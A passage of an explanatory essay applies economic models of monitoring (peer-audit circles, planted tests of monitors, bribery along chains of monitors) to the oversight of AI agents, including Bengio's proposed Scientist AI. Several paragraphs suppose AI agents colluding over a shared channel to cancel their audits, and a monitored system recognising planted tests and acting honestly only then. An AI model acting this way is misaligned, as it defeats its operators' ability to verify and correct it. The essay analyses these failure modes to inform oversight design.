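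Strulovici objects that each member of the circle has some influence over his own monitor. If A breaks a rule, he can offer to overlook C's laziness if C overlooks B's failure to report A.

Levine and Modica (2016), in *Peer discipline and incentives within groups*, worked out the conditions under which group members can enforce an agreement by auditing each other in a circle. The members first agree on something, such as contributing to a common pot. Each then audits the neighbour on one side. The first audit checks whether the neighbour kept the agreement, and every later audit checks whether he carried out his previous audit. If he seems to have failed, he pays a fine. After each round, chance decides whether there will be another.

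This uncertainty gives members a reason to keep auditing, because a member who skips an audit can never be sure that nobody will check.

Suppose, for example, that in the four-player game the fine is 20 tokens, an audit costs 4, and the first audit always detects a free rider. Later audits are less reliable. They catch only half of the members who skipped their own audit and wrongly flag a tenth of those who did it.

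A free rider gains 12 tokens, so there must be at least a 60 per cent chance that the audits begin, which makes his expected fine 12. A member who skips an audit saves 4 tokens and, if there is another round, becomes 40 percentage points more likely to pay the fine. The general condition is

chance of another round ≥ cost of an audit / (fine × increase in the risk of a fine)

which here is 4 / (20 × 0.4), or 50 per cent. Once the audits begin, they last two rounds on average. Including the mistaken fines, they cost each player 6 tokens, so each ends with 26. That is less than the 32 they would have if everyone could be trusted, but more than the 20 they would have if nobody contributed.

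If an audit cost 8 tokens instead, the required chance would be 100 per cent, and the audits would never stop. The circle therefore works only if auditing is cheap compared with the fine and auditors can tell fairly well whether their neighbour did the job.

Each member audits only one neighbour, so the work per person stays the same as the group grows. A circle can therefore support full contributions at any size if the public good is valuable enough. Levine and Modica illustrate this with farm lobbies. In 2010, subsidies came to 16 per cent of the value of farm output in Canada and 20 per cent in the European Union, although the EU was more than ten times as large. This comparison supports the model only weakly, because subsidies depend on many things besides how well farmers discipline each other.

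The basic model also leaves out false reports. Its auditors decide only whether to carry out the audit. They cannot invent or hide violations, which monitors did in many of the cases of bribery and false reporting.

### Calling off the audits

Once everyone has contributed, the audits have served their purpose and only cost the members money. Levine and Modica point out that if the members could meet again for free, they would agree to cancel the audits. Everyone would foresee this and have no reason to contribute in the first place.

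The circle therefore works only if a second meeting is hard to hold. In the example, the remaining audits cost each player 6 tokens on average, so a second meeting must cost them at least as much. But the scheme leaves each player only 6 tokens better off than if nobody contributed, so the first meeting must cost no more than 6. Levine and Modica suggest that members could make later meetings harder, for instance by smashing their mobile phones at the end of the first one.

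AI agents that share a message channel could, with little effort, hold a second meeting and agree to cancel the audits. An operator could prevent this by building the audits into the software. The operator would then be a monitor outside the circle, able to change the fines or switch off the audits, and the members would have no way to check it.

### Testing the monitor

An employer who cannot watch a monitor can still ask the monitor questions whose answers the employer already knows. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010), a working paper published in 2012, begins with Ann, who owns a restaurant and pays Bob to check each night that the cash in the till matches the bills. Only Bob knows whether he has counted. If Ann pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason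 to count.

Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob for reporting a mismatch on those nights and for reporting no mismatch on the others. He can be sure of earning his wage only by counting.

The same idea works for a monitor who watches other people. In Rahman's main example, an owner employs a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. The owner usually tells Friday to work but sometimes secretly tells him to shirk. Friday is paid only if he was told to work and Robinson confirms that he did. Robinson is paid only if his report matches what the owner told Friday to do.

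Suppose the owner tells Friday to shirk one day in five, and watching him costs Robinson 1 token. Robinson earns 2.5 tokens for correctly reporting work and 10 for correctly reporting shirking.

| What Robinson does | Average pay | Cost of watching | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches and reports what he sees | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Doesn't watch, always reports work | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Doesn't watch, always reports shirking | 2 | 0 | 2 |

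Robinson loses 1 token a day on average by not watching, and guessing at random would do no better. (With half these payments, as in Rahman's own figures, he would earn the same whether he watched or not, so the owner has to pay somewhat more to make watching worthwhile.)

The rarer report has to earn more. If every correct report earned 4 tokens, Robinson could report work every day without looking and gain 3.2 a day on average, compared with 3 for watching. The owner loses Friday's work on test days and may want fewer of them, but the reward for spotting a test must then rise. With one test in a hundred days, the reward would be 200 tokens. Robinson's average pay would still be 4, but an owner who could not pay more than 50 tokens at once would have to test more often. Rahman notes that a test need not interrupt Friday's work, because the owner could ask Friday to do something harmless,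 such as wearing socks of a different colour.

Organisations already use such tests. Rahman's examples include American airport security, which superimposes images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens, and police investigators who dropped wallets containing marked money near patrol officers to see who would hand them in. Operators of AI monitors can plant violations too. An AI monitor may not care about tokens, but the operator could still use the results to decide whether to replace it, provided that the monitor cannot distinguish planted violations from real ones.

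### Whether the tester needs a monitor

Rahman also has an answer to the regress. Suppose Robinson finds a lazier way of watching. If it ever changes what he reports, the owner can find an instruction to Friday that exposes the difference, and can make the lazier method cost Robinson money. If his reports would be the same whatever Friday did, the lazier method catches shirking equally well, so the owner has no reason to object and nobody needs to check for it. Robinson may then find a still lazier method, but if he has only a limited number to choose from, he must eventually run out.

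The owner could also cheat by lying about what Friday was told to do and refusing to pay Robinson. Rahman's main model rules this out by assuming that the instructions can be verified afterwards. He also describes a version with a second worker, in which Robinson and the workers pay each other and the payments always sum to zero. The owner then has no money at stake and no reason to lie, so nobody has to monitor the owner.

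This depends on Friday keeping his instructions secret. If he tells Robinson each morning what the owner asked him to do, Robinson can repeat it without watching and gain 4 tokens instead of 3. Friday can shirk every day and still earn his wage on the days when he was supposed to work. The owner then pays both of them for nothing, even though Robinson passes every test.

Rahman acknowledges this weakness. The owner can adjust the payments so that Friday has no reason to tell Robinson the truth, but cannot stop Robinson from buying the information. Rahman thinks the owner could prevent such deals if there were a second worker. He also points out that collusion is a problem for contracts in general, and that Robinson and Friday would have to communicate to collude, which may be difficult. Gujarat's back-checks had a similar weakness.

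### Why bribes can defeat a chain of any length

Strulovici asks what happens if the chain continues and monitors can bribe each other. In his model, someone may commit a crime, and a monitor decides whether to pay the cost of investigating him. The monitor then either accuses him or reports nothing. After an accusation, a second monitor can investigate whether the first had any evidence. If the second accuses the first of inventing the charge, a third can investigate the second, and so on. Each accuser earns a reward, and each person accused pays a fine. The case ends when a monitor reports nothing.

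The monitors care only about their pay, fines, bribes and costs, and they value each extra token equally. Any two neighbours in the chain can make a corrupt deal that benefits both, so a monitor who discovers wrongdoing by the previous one can hide it in return for a bribe.

Strulovici proves that if investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing and rewards have any upper limit, no monitor in the chain will investigate and report truthfully in any equilibrium without collusion. He focuses on equilibria without collusion because when rewards are too small to prevent it, monitors hide every true discovery, so any accusation they make is false.

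The proof depends on rewards increasing from one monitor to the next. Suppose that the criminal faces a fine of 10 tokens. The first monitor's reward for accusing him must be at least 10, because if it were 8, he could pay her 9 to keep quiet and both would be better off. But she will then make accusations without investigating unless she expects to lose at least 10 tokens for a false one. If false accusers are fined 80 per cent of the time, the fine must be at least 12.5. The second monitor's reward for accusing her must then also be at least 12.5, or she could bribe him, and the fine for a false accusation by him must be at least 15.6.

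| Monitor | Smallest reward that prevents a bribe |
|---|---|
| 1st | 10 |
| 2nd | 12.5 |
| 3rd | 15.6 |
| 11th | 93 |
| 12th | 116 |
| 21st | 867 |

If no reward can exceed 100 tokens, the twelfth monitor has no reason to investigate honestly. The eleventh then faces the same risk whether her accusation is true or false, so she has no reason to investigate either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier monitor, back to the first. Very few cases would ever reach the twelfth monitor, but the first monitor's honesty depends on what would happen if one did.

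Making fines for false accusers nearly certain does not solve the problem. Monitors could make them so by accusing everyone, but then the innocent would be fined too, and investigating before an accusation would be pointless. Some monitors have to investigate honestly, and honest investigators sometimes miss things. Strulovici shows that if rewards are limited, each reward must exceed the previous one by at least some fixed percentage. The rewards would eventually exceed any limit, so making the chain longer does not help.

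Strulovici concludes that no one will guard the guardians when rewards have a limit and neighbours can collude. This result applies to monitors who have no ethics, so it does not show that honest monitoring is impossible. Strulovici takes it as evidence of how much institutions depend on ethical behaviour.

The theorem also requires imperfect detection. If every investigation revealed the truth, rewards would not have to grow. Alechina and colleagues avoided the regress with an assumption of this kind. Software can sometimes come close to meeting it, for instance by checking a signed record of a payment.

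Strulovici also sketches a version in which monitors face investigation even if they report nothing. His result then holds if the chance of catching a monitor who made a false accusation and the chance of catching one who shirked or hid evidence add up to less than 100 per cent. Better detection may therefore make honest monitoring possible, though he does not prove that it would. Using several investigators at each level might also make bribery harder, but they would have to agree on what they had found.

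### Ending the chain with someone honest

A single honest monitor could solve the problem in Strulovici's example. Suppose the second monitor always investigates and refuses bribes simply because she thinks it is right, and she catches 80 per cent of false accusations. Any fine above 12.5 tokens deters the first monitor from inventing a charge for a reward of 10 tokens. The second monitor does not need a larger reward to stay honest, and nobody has to watch her.

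An honest monitor is hard to identify. A corrupt candidate would also claim to be honest, and would want the job more because of the bribes. A group could check candidates' past behaviour, but only if somebody had monitored them then. In a separate 2020 paper, Strulovici studied a decentralised arrangement that is immune to collusion and found that it too requires ethical behaviour when information is gradually lost.

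In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed an AI counterpart of the honest monitor, called Scientist AI. It would try to explain what it observed and answer questions, saying how uncertain its answers were, but it would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. One of its uses would be to monitor AI agents that do act, by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm. A safeguard would block the action if that probability was too high.

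Strulovici's theorem would not apply to a monitor that wants nothing. The monitors in his chain hide what they find because they want the bribe. A monitor that wants nothing would have no reason to accept one, or to falsely accuse an agent to earn a reward or remove a rival.

Somebody would still have to verify that the system had no goals and that its answers were honest. Its own assurance would be worthless, because a dishonest system would say the same. An operator could use Rahman's method and ask it questions whose answers the operator already knew. If it answered 300 such questions truthfully, the operator could be about 95 per cent confident that it misleads people in fewer than 1 per cent of similar cases. The result would reveal little about cases unlike the tests, and a system with hidden goals might recognise a test and answer honestly only then. An operator who used a second AI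 system to check the first would need to know that the second was honest and that the two did not share faults.

A monitor can also fail when it has nothing to gain, as both Seymour Cash and Krishnan's auditors did. A system without goals might resist persuasion better if it only estimated probabilities and never negotiated, but operators would have to test that resistance separately from its honesty.

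The system would also leave the most important decisions to people, who would have to define harm and choose the probability at which the safeguard blocks an action. If the system correctly estimates a 3 per cent chance that an action will cause serious harm, the safeguard blocks the action at a threshold of 1 per cent but allows it at 5 per cent. An operator under pressure to keep its agents working could raise the threshold without making the monitor's estimates any less accurate.
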